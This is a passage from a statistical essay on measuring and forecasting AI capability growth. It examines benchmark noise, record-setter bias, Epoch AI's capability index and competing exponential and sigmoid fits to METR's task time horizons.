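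Real scores scatter far more than sampling error alone would produce. When Ho and colleagues fitted the model above to 38 benchmarks, its mean squared error in cross-validation was 0.0098, or a typical prediction error of 10 percentage points. That is almost three times the largest sampling error for a test of 200 questions.

### Set-up and leaked questions

Some of the extra scatter comes from differences in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra on a test of unfamiliar interactive environments. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which lets a model carry forward notes of its choice, and 99.9% with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

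OpenAI also found this effect with its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same test. The harness had discarded the model's private reasoning and cut off the older parts of long conversations, and changing these two settings tripled the score.

Both GPT-6 Astra scores may be useful, since people want to know what a model can do in a common set-up and in the best one. But if a chart uses one harness for older models and another for newer ones, some of the rise will come from the harness. This risk applies to the data of Ho and colleagues, because scores from outside sources generally came from different set-ups. When a model had several scores on one benchmark, they kept the highest.

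Leaked questions raise scores too. Suppose a model memorised the answers to 20% of a test during training and can solve half of the rest. It will score 60% instead of 50%. A longer test with the same share of leaked questions would have a smaller sampling error but the same bias.

Developers may also tune their models to well-known tests or publish only their best results. To check for this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks on which at least one leading developer had published a score with benchmarks on which none had. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about 2.6 months of progress at their estimated rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced differences as large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. This is only mildly reassuring, because a comparison of 19 benchmarks could easily miss a moderate effect. It also could not detect leaks that affected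 both groups equally.

### Plotting only the record-setters

Many charts of AI progress include a model only if it beat every earlier one. Epoch AI describes this as the default in its own past analyses and in METR's. This is a sensible way to track the best available ability, but it guarantees that the plotted series rises.

Suppose ten models have the same true score of 50% on a 200-question test. Sampling error alone will spread out their measured scores, and the highest will be about 55% on average. The models will set nearly three records on average in order of release, counting the first, so a chart of only the record scores will usually show progress where there was none. The errors also persist, as in cumulative case counts, because a lucky score remains the record until another model beats it.

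A trend line fitted only to record-setting models also can't show a pause until the next record arrives. Epoch AI's trend of 14 ECI points a year is a straight line fitted to 13 such models, the last of which, Claude Fable 5, came out on 9 June 2026 and scored 162.5. No later model had beaten that score when Epoch AI took its data on 1 September. The fit excluded the later models, which fell short, and the line had risen to about 165. The 90% prediction interval for the next record-setter was then about 162 to 171, so the pause was too short to count as evidence of a slowdown.

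More frequent releases can also make progress look faster. To check for this, Epoch AI repeated its analysis in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* with three other series: major named releases only, the best score available on each day, and straight lines between records. Its main conclusions stayed the same.

### Logistic and Gompertz fits to five benchmarks

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted curves to record scores on five well-known benchmarks. MMLU covers general knowledge, GSM8K school arithmetic, MATH competition mathematics, HumanEval programming and GPQA Diamond graduate-level science. The data came from 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025, but each benchmark had only 7 to 10 record scores. Krakauer compared a straight line with logistic and Gompertz curves that each had four parameters, and chose between them by the Akaike criterion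 (AIC), where lower is better:

| Benchmark | Records | AIC, logistic | AIC, Gompertz | AIC, line | Ceiling of chosen sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 | 94% |
| GSM8K | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 | line chosen |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 | line chosen |
| HumanEval | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 | 104% |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 | 92% |

The logistic and Gompertz curves are never more than 1.3 apart, and analysts usually treat gaps below 2 as too small to matter, so these data don't distinguish between the two sigmoids. For MMLU and GSM8K, they don't distinguish a sigmoid from a line either. Only GPQA Diamond strongly favours a sigmoid, by 12.9, while MATH favours the line by 7.5.

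Even the result for GPQA Diamond depends on which version of the Akaike criterion is used. With so few points, statisticians recommend the corrected version, which adds 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1), where n is the number of points and K is the number of fitted parameters, including the size of the errors. For eight points, this adds 30 to each sigmoid's score and 6 to the line's, which puts the line ahead by 11. The line is also ahead on the other four benchmarks. Eight points are too few to justify a curve with four parameters, even though a straight line must eventually be wrong because it would pass 100%.

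The fit for HumanEval treated the ceiling as unknown and estimated it at 104%, which is impossible. Krakauer interprets this as a sign that HumanEval had not yet saturated. A simpler interpretation is that the data could not determine the ceiling to within a few points, and that the fit should have used the known limit of 100%.

The other two ceilings are possible but uncertain. GPQA Diamond's 92% could reflect faulty questions or the low-ceiling bias that affects early sigmoid fits. The chart examined in *Large language models are not improving exponentially* shows scores reaching about 94% by March 2026. With 198 questions, the sampling error at that level is nearly 2 points, so these scores don't rule out a 92% ceiling, but they don't support one either.

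These record series leave out considerable scatter. Across all the models in Krakauer's data, a linear trend in release date explained 47% of the variation in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores.

### Joining many tests into one scale

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, is a way around the ceilings of single tests. It uses right and wrong answers to estimate the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. This puts people who took different exams on one scale, if the exams overlap enough.

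Suppose an older model scores 95% on an easy test and 27% on a hard one, and both tests have a slope of 1. By the formula for σ, the model's ability is 3 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 4 units harder. If a newer model scores 73% on the hard test, its ability is 1 unit above that test's difficulty and 2 units above the older model's ability. On the easy test, those 2 units would raise the score only from 95% to 99%.

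We can also use the overlap to compare slopes. The gap in ability between two models is the same on every test, so if their log-odds differ twice as much on one test as on another, the first test has twice the slope. The scale's unit and zero point remain arbitrary, and Ho and colleagues fixed them by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

Their fit covered 179 models and 1,324 scores. Each score was a model's average on a benchmark, because results for individual questions were often unavailable. The fit did not use release dates or computing power, so it did not assume that ability rises over time. When they plotted the ability estimates by date, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

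They also found a possible change of pace in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, but their method flagged an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that had none. The later rate was also 1.95 times the earlier one, just short of the threshold of 2 that they had set.

The ECI is the continually updated version of this method. It combines 41 benchmarks, and Epoch AI sets its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, a later analysis, fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well they predicted later data. Separate straight lines for reasoning and other models predicted best overall on three measures: the ECI, a mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. A single straight line predicted best on an index built from WeirdML.

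This out-of-sample test is much better evidence than a high R². But none of the eight curves was a sigmoid. The smooth ones were all straight or bent upwards, so the test can't show whether a curve that levels off would have predicted the ECI equally well.

### Do equal steps on the scale mean equal gains?

Epoch AI describes the ECI as linear, so that "in theory" a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. When the index was launched, for example, a 5-point gain roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, progress of 14 ECI points a year would be linear in ECI but exponential in time horizon, with a doubling time of about four months.

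A more basic objection is that no scale of AI capability has equal intervals. The psychologist Joel Michell has long made a similar criticism of human testing, where researchers tend to assume that abilities are quantitative without testing whether they are. For example, one could replace the ECI value, c, with a new measure of ability, C = 2^(c/14). If c rises by 14 points a year, C doubles every year. Both measures predict the same test scores if the formula relating ability to scores is rewritten to match. The scores alone therefore can't show whether ability is growing linearly or exponentially.

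The ECI rules out such alternatives by assuming that every test has a logistic curve in c and that these curves differ only in slope and difficulty. Ho and colleagues also tried a form in which the score rises in a straight line from 0% to 100% and then stays flat. Its R² was 0.868, compared with 0.864 for the logistic form, so the fits give no good reason to prefer either one. On a single test, going from 85% to 95% takes the same increase in c as going from 50% to 60% under the straight-line form, but three times the increase under the logistic form.

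The choice of tests can also distort the scale. Designers aim for tasks that are hard but not impossible for current models, so benchmarks change as models do. If new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appear at the same time as models that are especially good at reasoning, the scale will favour those models' strengths. This could explain some of the acceleration in 2024. The steady trend on WeirdML is consistent with that explanation, but Epoch AI offers two others. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on working under those limits. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

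The ECI agrees with METR's time horizon, which has a natural unit, and this partly answers the objection. Ho and colleagues fitted estimated ability against the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models that had one, and the fit had an R² of 0.85 on the rest. This supports the ranking of the models more than the spacing between them. Ability and the time horizon both rose over the same years, so the R² could be high even if the true relation were curved.

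Many useful conclusions don't require a scale with equal intervals. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the order of the models or the date on which the best one passes a given level. If new models got the same scores as old ones on tests that still had room for improvement, ability on those tests would have stopped rising on any scale.

Claims about speeding up or slowing down, such as the date of an inflection point, are more vulnerable because they depend on which gains count as equal. Sheep counts don't have this problem, because 2,000 sheep are twice as many as 1,000 whatever curve one fits. For AI, a forecaster can still choose the scale on which a simple trend has best predicted later results, but success at forecasting would not show that the scale's steps are equal amounts of intelligence.

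### Information left in saturated tests

Models that get nearly every question right may still differ in how they reach their answers. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests whether those differences can predict ability on harder questions. The researchers selected questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. For the next half-year's models, they based their predictions only on transcripts of correct answers to those questions.

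The best method used a language model to judge which of two transcripts came from the more capable model. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's mean squared error was 0.26, about a fifth that of a baseline that used only the saturated scores. Scoring transcripts one at a time, or using simple features such as length, did not do significantly better than the baseline.

The baseline was easy to beat, however, because it allowed for no progress. Every model had a perfect score on the easy questions, so the baseline assigned each new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models. A baseline that extended the recent trend would have been a harder test. The method also relies on the models' reasoning, which developers may withhold. Hiding it made the error three to four times as large in coding, cybersecurity and science.

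The results were less consistent in earlier periods. In mathematics and science, the comparisons did not beat the baseline in four of the ten periods tested. Judges from late 2024 also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, a kind of model that the earlier transcripts did not include.

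## Exponential and sigmoid fits to the METR time horizon

METR's time horizon measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete, where a task's length is the time a skilled human needs for it. This measure avoids the 100% limit that makes benchmark scores level off. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and reported that human time strongly predicted whether a model would succeed. The horizon of the best models has since grown from minutes to days, and analysts disagree about which curve describes that growth.

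### How METR estimates a time horizon

To measure how long each task takes people, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt it, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It uses expert estimates where it has no reliable times. Each AI model then attempts every task about six to eight times, and METR records each attempt as a pass or a failure.

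METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the formula that turns these results into a horizon:

p = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, and σ is the same logistic function as in the formula for benchmark scores. METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope β measures how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer.

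For example, the forum post *tdko's shortform* lists METR's time-horizon estimates for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two numbers imply a slope of about 0.8, and the formula gives a 26% chance of success on an eight-hour task. That figure is an average, and success rates can differ widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

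METR plots the logarithm of h against each model's release date and fits a straight line. The line corresponds to exponential growth in h, and its slope gives the doubling time. The original data, from 2019 to early 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months.

The logistic curve for each model is therefore different from the trend in h over release dates. The logistic curve relates the model's success rate to task length, and its maximum is 100%. That maximum does not limit h, which can be any positive number of hours, so the trend could in principle rise forever.

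METR can only measure horizons up to about the length of its longest tasks. If a model passes most of those, the fitted 50% point lies beyond them and depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR now warns on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The largest errors are therefore in the most recent measurements, which matter most for estimating a ceiling.

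### METR's case against a logistic trend

METR calls a logistic trend a poor fit because it has seen no evidence of exponential growth slowing. It adds that when the data cover only the left side of a logistic curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

The point about ceilings agrees with the calculations for early sigmoid data, but "poor fit" is the wrong description because a distant ceiling hardly affects the early curve. At a horizon of three hours, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1,000 hours lies 0.3% below the exponential with the same start and early growth rate. The absence of a slowdown is therefore evidence against a ceiling near current horizons, but not against a distant one. This gives METR a good reason not to publish a fitted ceiling, but it doesn't show that growth will stay exponential.

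### The sigmoid fit of Ge, Bastani and Bastani

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a three-parameter logistic curve to METR's horizon estimates for 15 models that were state of the art at release, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The fit minimised the squared error in the horizon itself rather than in its logarithm.

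The new sigmoid's fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, about five and a half months before the last model in the data. METR's 2025 paper mentioned a logistic fit with an inflection point far in the future. The mean squared error was 27 for the new sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures must be in square minutes, since every horizon in the data was under three hours. The typical error was about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

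Early sigmoid fits are biased, so the date alone is weak evidence of a slowdown. The fitted ceiling is easier to test. The paper doesn't state the ceiling, but a reader can estimate it quite well from the other numbers, because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point.

tdko lists METR's estimates for the models on either side of that date: 92 minutes for o3, which came out in April 2025, and 110 minutes for Grok 4, which came out in July. A straight line between them passes through 103 minutes on 6 June, which puts the ceiling at about 206 minutes, or 3.4 hours.

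The published error also limits how high the ceiling can be. A mean squared error of 27.37 over 15 models is a total of 411, so the curve can't be more than about 20 minutes (the square root of 411) from any model's time horizon. The curve was therefore at most about 130 minutes when Grok 4 came out. The inflection point, at half the ceiling, came before that, so the ceiling must be less than 4 hours 21 minutes.

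### Fitting minutes or their logarithms

Ge and colleagues fit horizons in minutes, while METR fits their logarithms. The latest models have the longest horizons, so they dominate the fit in minutes but not the fit in logarithms. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and a curve that predicts 8 minutes adds 16 to the sum of squared errors. A curve that misses GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 162 minutes by 10% adds 262. In logarithms, the GPT-4 error adds about 50 times as much as the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max error.

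The plain sigmoid fits the 2025 estimates closely but fits the earlier models very badly. With a ceiling of 206 minutes, it needs an early doubling time of about three months to pass near the 2025 estimates. Extending the curve backwards at that pace gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, a twelfth of METR's estimate, and GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second. Both errors are small when measured in minutes, at less than 4 minutes for GPT-4 and even less for GPT-2.

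Whether to fit the horizon in minutes or in logarithms depends on the errors, and METR's uncertainty favours logarithms. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350. Both ends differ from the estimate by a factor of 2.16, so the range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale but not in minutes. A constant error in minutes would also be implausible, because even 5 minutes would exceed GPT-4's whole horizon.

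The range for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 275 minutes wide, while the sigmoid's typical error was 5 minutes. Part of that uncertainty is shared by all the models because they attempted many of the same tasks, so the differences between their time horizons are known more precisely than the time horizons themselves. Even so, a fit with a typical error of 5 minutes is closer than the data justify, and the sigmoid's advantage of 27 over 340 is weak evidence that the trend is bending.

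The comparison also favours the sigmoid because METR did not fit its exponential to minimise errors in minutes, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. An exponential fitted to minutes would have had an error of at most 340, and probably much less, although it would also have fitted the early models poorly.

None of this proves that log horizon grows linearly with time. GPT-2 and its immediate successors strongly influence the fit to log horizon, but METR estimated their horizons from very short tasks, and a forecaster may care more about the last two years than about 2019. METR's reported R² of 0.98 does not prove linearity either, for the same reasons that a high R² failed to identify the growth law of simulated populations.

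### A product of two sigmoids

A single sigmoid has no explanation for why growth should slow, so Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two sources of progress. "Base" ability comes from larger models and more data. "Reasoning" ability comes from the extra training behind reasoning models, the first of which was OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. The model multiplies the two:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

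Here b and r are sigmoids in the release date, γ₁ and γ₂ set their weights, and r applies only to models with reasoning switched on. Multiplying b and r reflects the assumption that reasoning can't exist without a strong base model and makes a strong one much more useful.

They fitted this model directly to the passes and failures on METR's tasks, and estimated inflection points of 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. According to this model, base ability was already levelling off when reasoning began to lift the horizon, and the horizon will level off too unless there is a new breakthrough.

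The paper fits two models to the same data, and they put the slowdown at different times. The plain sigmoid was past its inflection point in June 2025, while the two-part model gave projections similar to METR's exponential until about July 2026. The estimated date of the slowdown therefore depends largely on the form of the curve.

Ge and colleagues compared several versions of the two-part model by their squared error in minutes:

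| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 27 |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible splines | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

They took the two-part sigmoid's lower error than the other two-part versions as a sign that sigmoid growth is more plausible than exponential growth. The last row of the table is a reason to doubt this. The two-part exponential becomes an ordinary exponential when γ₂ is close to zero, so it could have matched METR's error of 340. Its error was eight times as large because the authors fitted it to passes and failures, with priors on the parameters, and then measured its error in minutes. The errors in the table therefore depend on both the shape of each curve and how it was fitted.

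The paper also contains a theorem about products of sigmoids. It takes k sigmoids with inflection points at α, 2α and so on up to kα, where α is at least 2, and multiplies them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Before x = 0, the product grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last inflection points, it is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²). After the last inflection point, it stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling.

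The relative growth rate of a single σ(x) is 1 − σ(x), which is close to 1 before the inflection point and close to 0 after it. When factors multiply, their relative growth rates add, so the relative growth rate of f is roughly the number of sigmoids that have not yet levelled off. With three sigmoids and α = 4, the rate is about 3 at x = 0, 2 at x = 6, 1 at x = 10 and 0.1 at x = 14.

A series of passing technologies can thus sustain rapid growth for a long time and still end in a plateau. But the plateau follows from assuming a finite number of technologies, and the theorem doesn't determine how many there will be or when the last one will arrive. The theorem's sigmoids are evenly spaced and equally steep, which implies that relative growth falls at each stage, whereas METR's doubling time has shortened. Later technologies would need steeper sigmoids than earlier ones to match that trend.

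The authors acknowledge most of these limits. They say that they tested every curve only on the data used to fit it, that their models had more parameters than METR's, and that they had no independent evidence for multiplying the components or for using only two. They also wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that they were not offering a rigorous forecast. The later version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and adds a call for better methods of evaluating AI forecasts.

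### Later models and the fitted ceiling

Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the plain sigmoid's ceiling when the paper came out. METR added the model to its page on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, with an estimated horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes, the figure quoted in the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). The sigmoid gives about 2 hours 40 minutes for late November 2025, when the model was released. Adding the model to the data without refitting the sigmoid would have raised the sigmoid's mean squared error from 27 to about 1,000.

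The estimate for Opus 4.5 was too uncertain to refute the ceiling of 3.4 hours by itself. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which introduced a larger set of tasks, reports that the upper end of the confidence interval was 4.4 times the estimate with the old tasks and 2.3 times with the new ones. If the lower end was below the estimate by about the same factor, the interval included 3.4 hours in both cases.

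Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. She gave these figures two days after METR corrected an error in its calculations. Even the lower bound is above 4 hours 21 minutes, the highest ceiling compatible with the sigmoid's published error.

Cotra warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally, because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a human. Counting solved tasks avoids the fitted curve, though it still depends on those guesses. According to Cotra's post, Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and four of them reliably. Solving a task once is a low bar, since a model with a 10% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in six attempts nearly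 half the time. But the count makes it hard to dismiss the result as a product of the curve.

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and posted the notice about measurements above 16 hours. By then, the old tasks were too easy for METR to measure the best models precisely.

METR's next update, published in November, was *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presented new evidence on public models and noted in its full title that capabilities are getting harder to measure. The update includes tasks that would take humans far longer than the original ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarised a report in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The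 Information as reporting that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take humans about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

For a fair comparison, an exponential should start from the same data as the sigmoid. Two exponentials in the table start from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in November 2025. One uses METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. The other uses four months, the middle of the three-to-five-month range that, according to the forum post *METR Time Horizons*, METR mentioned in 2025 as a possible recent rate.

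| Forecast or result | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sigmoid | 3.0 hours | 3.4 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 7 months | 3.5 hours | 9 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 4 months | 4.2 hours | 22 hours |
| Reported result | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about a working week |

Every forecast was too low, and the sigmoid's was the furthest off. The three February forecasts were so close that a result of 4 hours would not have distinguished between them. The highest November forecast is more than six times the lowest, and a 40-hour working week is about 12 times the sigmoid's ceiling.

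The slower exponential also did badly. In January, Cotra used a similar long-run rate to get a little under 20 hours for the end of 2026, and raised her median forecast to 24 hours in case growth had sped up. By March she thought even 24 hours was much too low.

METR changed its tasks between the fit and these results, so the horizons are not on exactly the same scale. But for a 3.4-hour ceiling to be correct, the change in tasks would have to account for a 3.5-fold increase by February and a 12-fold increase by November.

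The two-part model has a higher ceiling, which later results also seem to have passed. On 6 June 2026, its reasoning component is at half its final value and its base component is already past half, so the final horizon is less than four times the horizon on that date. At that point the model still roughly follows METR's exponential, which reaches 5.2 hours by June 2026 if extended from the last data point at a seven-month doubling time. The ceiling is therefore below about 21 hours, or half a working week. This test is less exact than the one for the plain sigmoid because it relies on the two projections being "similar" and on the November figure.

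Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks a paper on METR's graph first in a list of premature forecasts of a plateau, ahead of official forecasts that repeatedly predicted new solar power would level off. The essay acknowledges that falling birth rates, another of its examples, must flatten out eventually. Time horizons could also plateau later. If the ceiling were 1,000 hours, growth at 40 hours would still be at 96% of its early rate, and the doubling time would have lengthened only from 3.6 months to 3.75. METR could not detect that difference with its current tasks. The later results rule out a ceiling near three and a half hours, but not one at a few hundred hours or more.

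### Four trends that fit equally well

Estimating the horizons first and fitting a trend afterwards treats each horizon as exactly known. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, estimated the horizons and the trend together with a Bayesian version of item response theory, the method behind Epoch AI's index. In this model, a task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time it takes a human, plus a random term, because two tasks that take humans equally long may not be equally hard for an AI.

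Moss then tried four shapes for ability over time. A straight line means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic bends upwards, a power law can bend either way, and a saturating curve levels off. This saturating curve differs from Ge and colleagues' sigmoid because it describes ability, which is on a logarithmic scale of task length, while their sigmoid describes the horizon in minutes.

All four fitted about equally well. Their scores on a standard measure of how well a model predicts observations left out of the fit differed by at most about 6 points, and they were also almost equally well calibrated. But the dates at which they reached longer horizons were years apart:

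| Trend in ability | 50% horizon of one month (95% interval) | 50% horizon of 125 years (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
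| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Each interval assumes that its own trend is correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which trend to use. Moss added that the intervals are too narrow even if the trend is correct, because the analysis treated the human times as known.

The score is calculated by leaving out one observation at a time, so it tests whether a trend can fill a gap among results from the same period. It does not test whether the trend can predict later AI models, which would separate the four shapes. A saturating trend that matches the past could therefore have the same score as an accelerating one.

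Thomas Kwa of METR replied that the analysis used only the models in the newer data set, while METR has data back to 2019. He guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole range best. Moss then combined the two data sets and found that the scores differed by even less, about 3 points. The older models put a kink in the trend that no single smooth curve fit well. Moss did not try a line with a break in it, although that seemed a natural choice.

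The dispute over 80% horizons was sharper. Moss had written that METR's were about ten times too long because they described a task of typical difficulty for its length. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on such a task, but half of the tasks of that length are easier by three units of log-odds and half are harder by three. Its success rates on the two halves are then 99% and 17%, which average 58%. Tasks must be shorter for the average to reach 80%. At 50% the effects of the easier and harder tasks cancel, so the headline 50% horizons don't change.

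Kwa answered that METR's curve is already closer to the average success rate, because METR fits it to all tasks of each length, easy and hard. For the most recent model, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, between Moss's figures of 110 minutes for a typical task and 5 minutes for the average. Moss accepted that the description of METR's method had been wrong.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss's horizons came out short because the analysis mixed tasks that had measured human times with tasks whose times METR had only estimated. He recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both a measured and an estimated time, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Errors that large make tasks of the same nominal length look more varied than they are.

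The disagreement is about the level of the 80% horizon and hardly affects the growth rate. Moss found that the stricter definition delayed the forecasts by about a year for the accelerating trends and by somewhat under two years for the straight line. Assuming exponential growth, Moss estimated a doubling time of 4.3 months (interval 3.7 to 5.1), close to METR's own estimate.

### How far the trend depends on human times

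METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) drops that assumption. It uses results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models, and converts human time into difficulty with a flexible curve that is the same for every model.

The curve was close to straight except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for an AI, whatever their length. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

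Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve in five rounds, each time fitting it to about four-fifths of the task families and predicting results on the rest. Both versions of the curve beat a slightly improved form of METR's method on all 12 of their measures. Most of the gain came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals.

They do not challenge the exponential growth on METR's plot. Their more flexible model also estimates each AI's ability directly, without converting it to a length of time. They rescaled these abilities and found them almost identical to METR's log horizons, closer than their own corrected horizons were. METR's straight line therefore seems to track a general ability on these tasks, even where the conversion into minutes is inaccurate.

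Because of that conversion, the horizon can speed up or slow down even if ability rises steadily. It grows quickly over task lengths where difficulty hardly changes and slowly where difficulty climbs steeply, so a steep range could look like the start of a plateau and a flat one like an acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the relationship between difficulty and task length may not stay linear for tasks longer than the roughly 30 hours in their data. The November update extended into that range, so a change of pace there could come from the tasks rather than from ability.

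The human times are another source of error. METR lacked usable measurements for 29% of the 228 tasks, and the problem is worst for the longest tasks. It reported measuring human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, worked out how such gaps affect the results. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

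The doubling time is steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor adds the same amount to every logarithm, which shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. Such an error would not explain why the plain sigmoid's ceiling is below Opus 4.6's horizon. Multiplying all horizons by 2.3 would raise the ceiling from 3.4 to 7.8 hours, but it would also raise Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 to 28 hours.

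An error that grows with task length would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks. On METR's figures, the time horizon doubled 7.5 times between GPT-4 (4 minutes) and Opus 4.6 (12 hours). If METR did assign more skilled people to the harder tasks, and an ordinary professional would take twice the recorded time on the long ones, the true number of doublings over the same period would be 8.5, and the doubling time would be 12% shorter.

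The choice of tasks can also change the slope, and METR describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to the task mix. The finding of steady, fast doubling is therefore robust to how analysts process METR's data, but it is less certain to hold for a different set of tasks.

### Horizons inside AI companies

METR chose self-contained tasks whose answers a program can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the resulting trend with figures that OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI. He used Epoch AI's index to estimate an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours on METR's scale for the best model on 1 September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's central figure for its internal work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

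Part of this gap comes from comparing different models. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. His figures for METR's scale are also converted from the index rather than measured by METR, and a conversion fitted to shorter horizons may be inaccurate at longer ones.

A large gap in level is not surprising, since METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, that its human times are for someone new to a project, and that horizons across all economically valuable tasks probably range over several orders of magnitude. If the horizon on real work were always 33 times shorter than on METR's tasks, it would follow the same exponential about five doublings later, which is a year and a half at 3.6 months per doubling.

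Naam also makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening. He reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If that continued, the doubling time on METR's tasks would not apply to the companies' own research. But this is only four months of data from one company, and the measured growth could also have slowed because staff changed which tasks they gave to AI.

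METR's November update found a similar divide. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily check either kind of work, which makes it harder to train models on it. Time horizons for such work could level off while those for software tasks keep doubling.

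## Extrapolation when compute and training methods keep changing

Companies improve AI models with more computing power, better algorithms, new kinds of training and, increasingly, AI help with the research. A curve fitted to release dates uses the date as a proxy for all of these, so it works only while they keep changing at their usual pace. Even the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, which separates base ability from reasoning, makes each part a function of the date.

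### What drives progress, and how fast it grows

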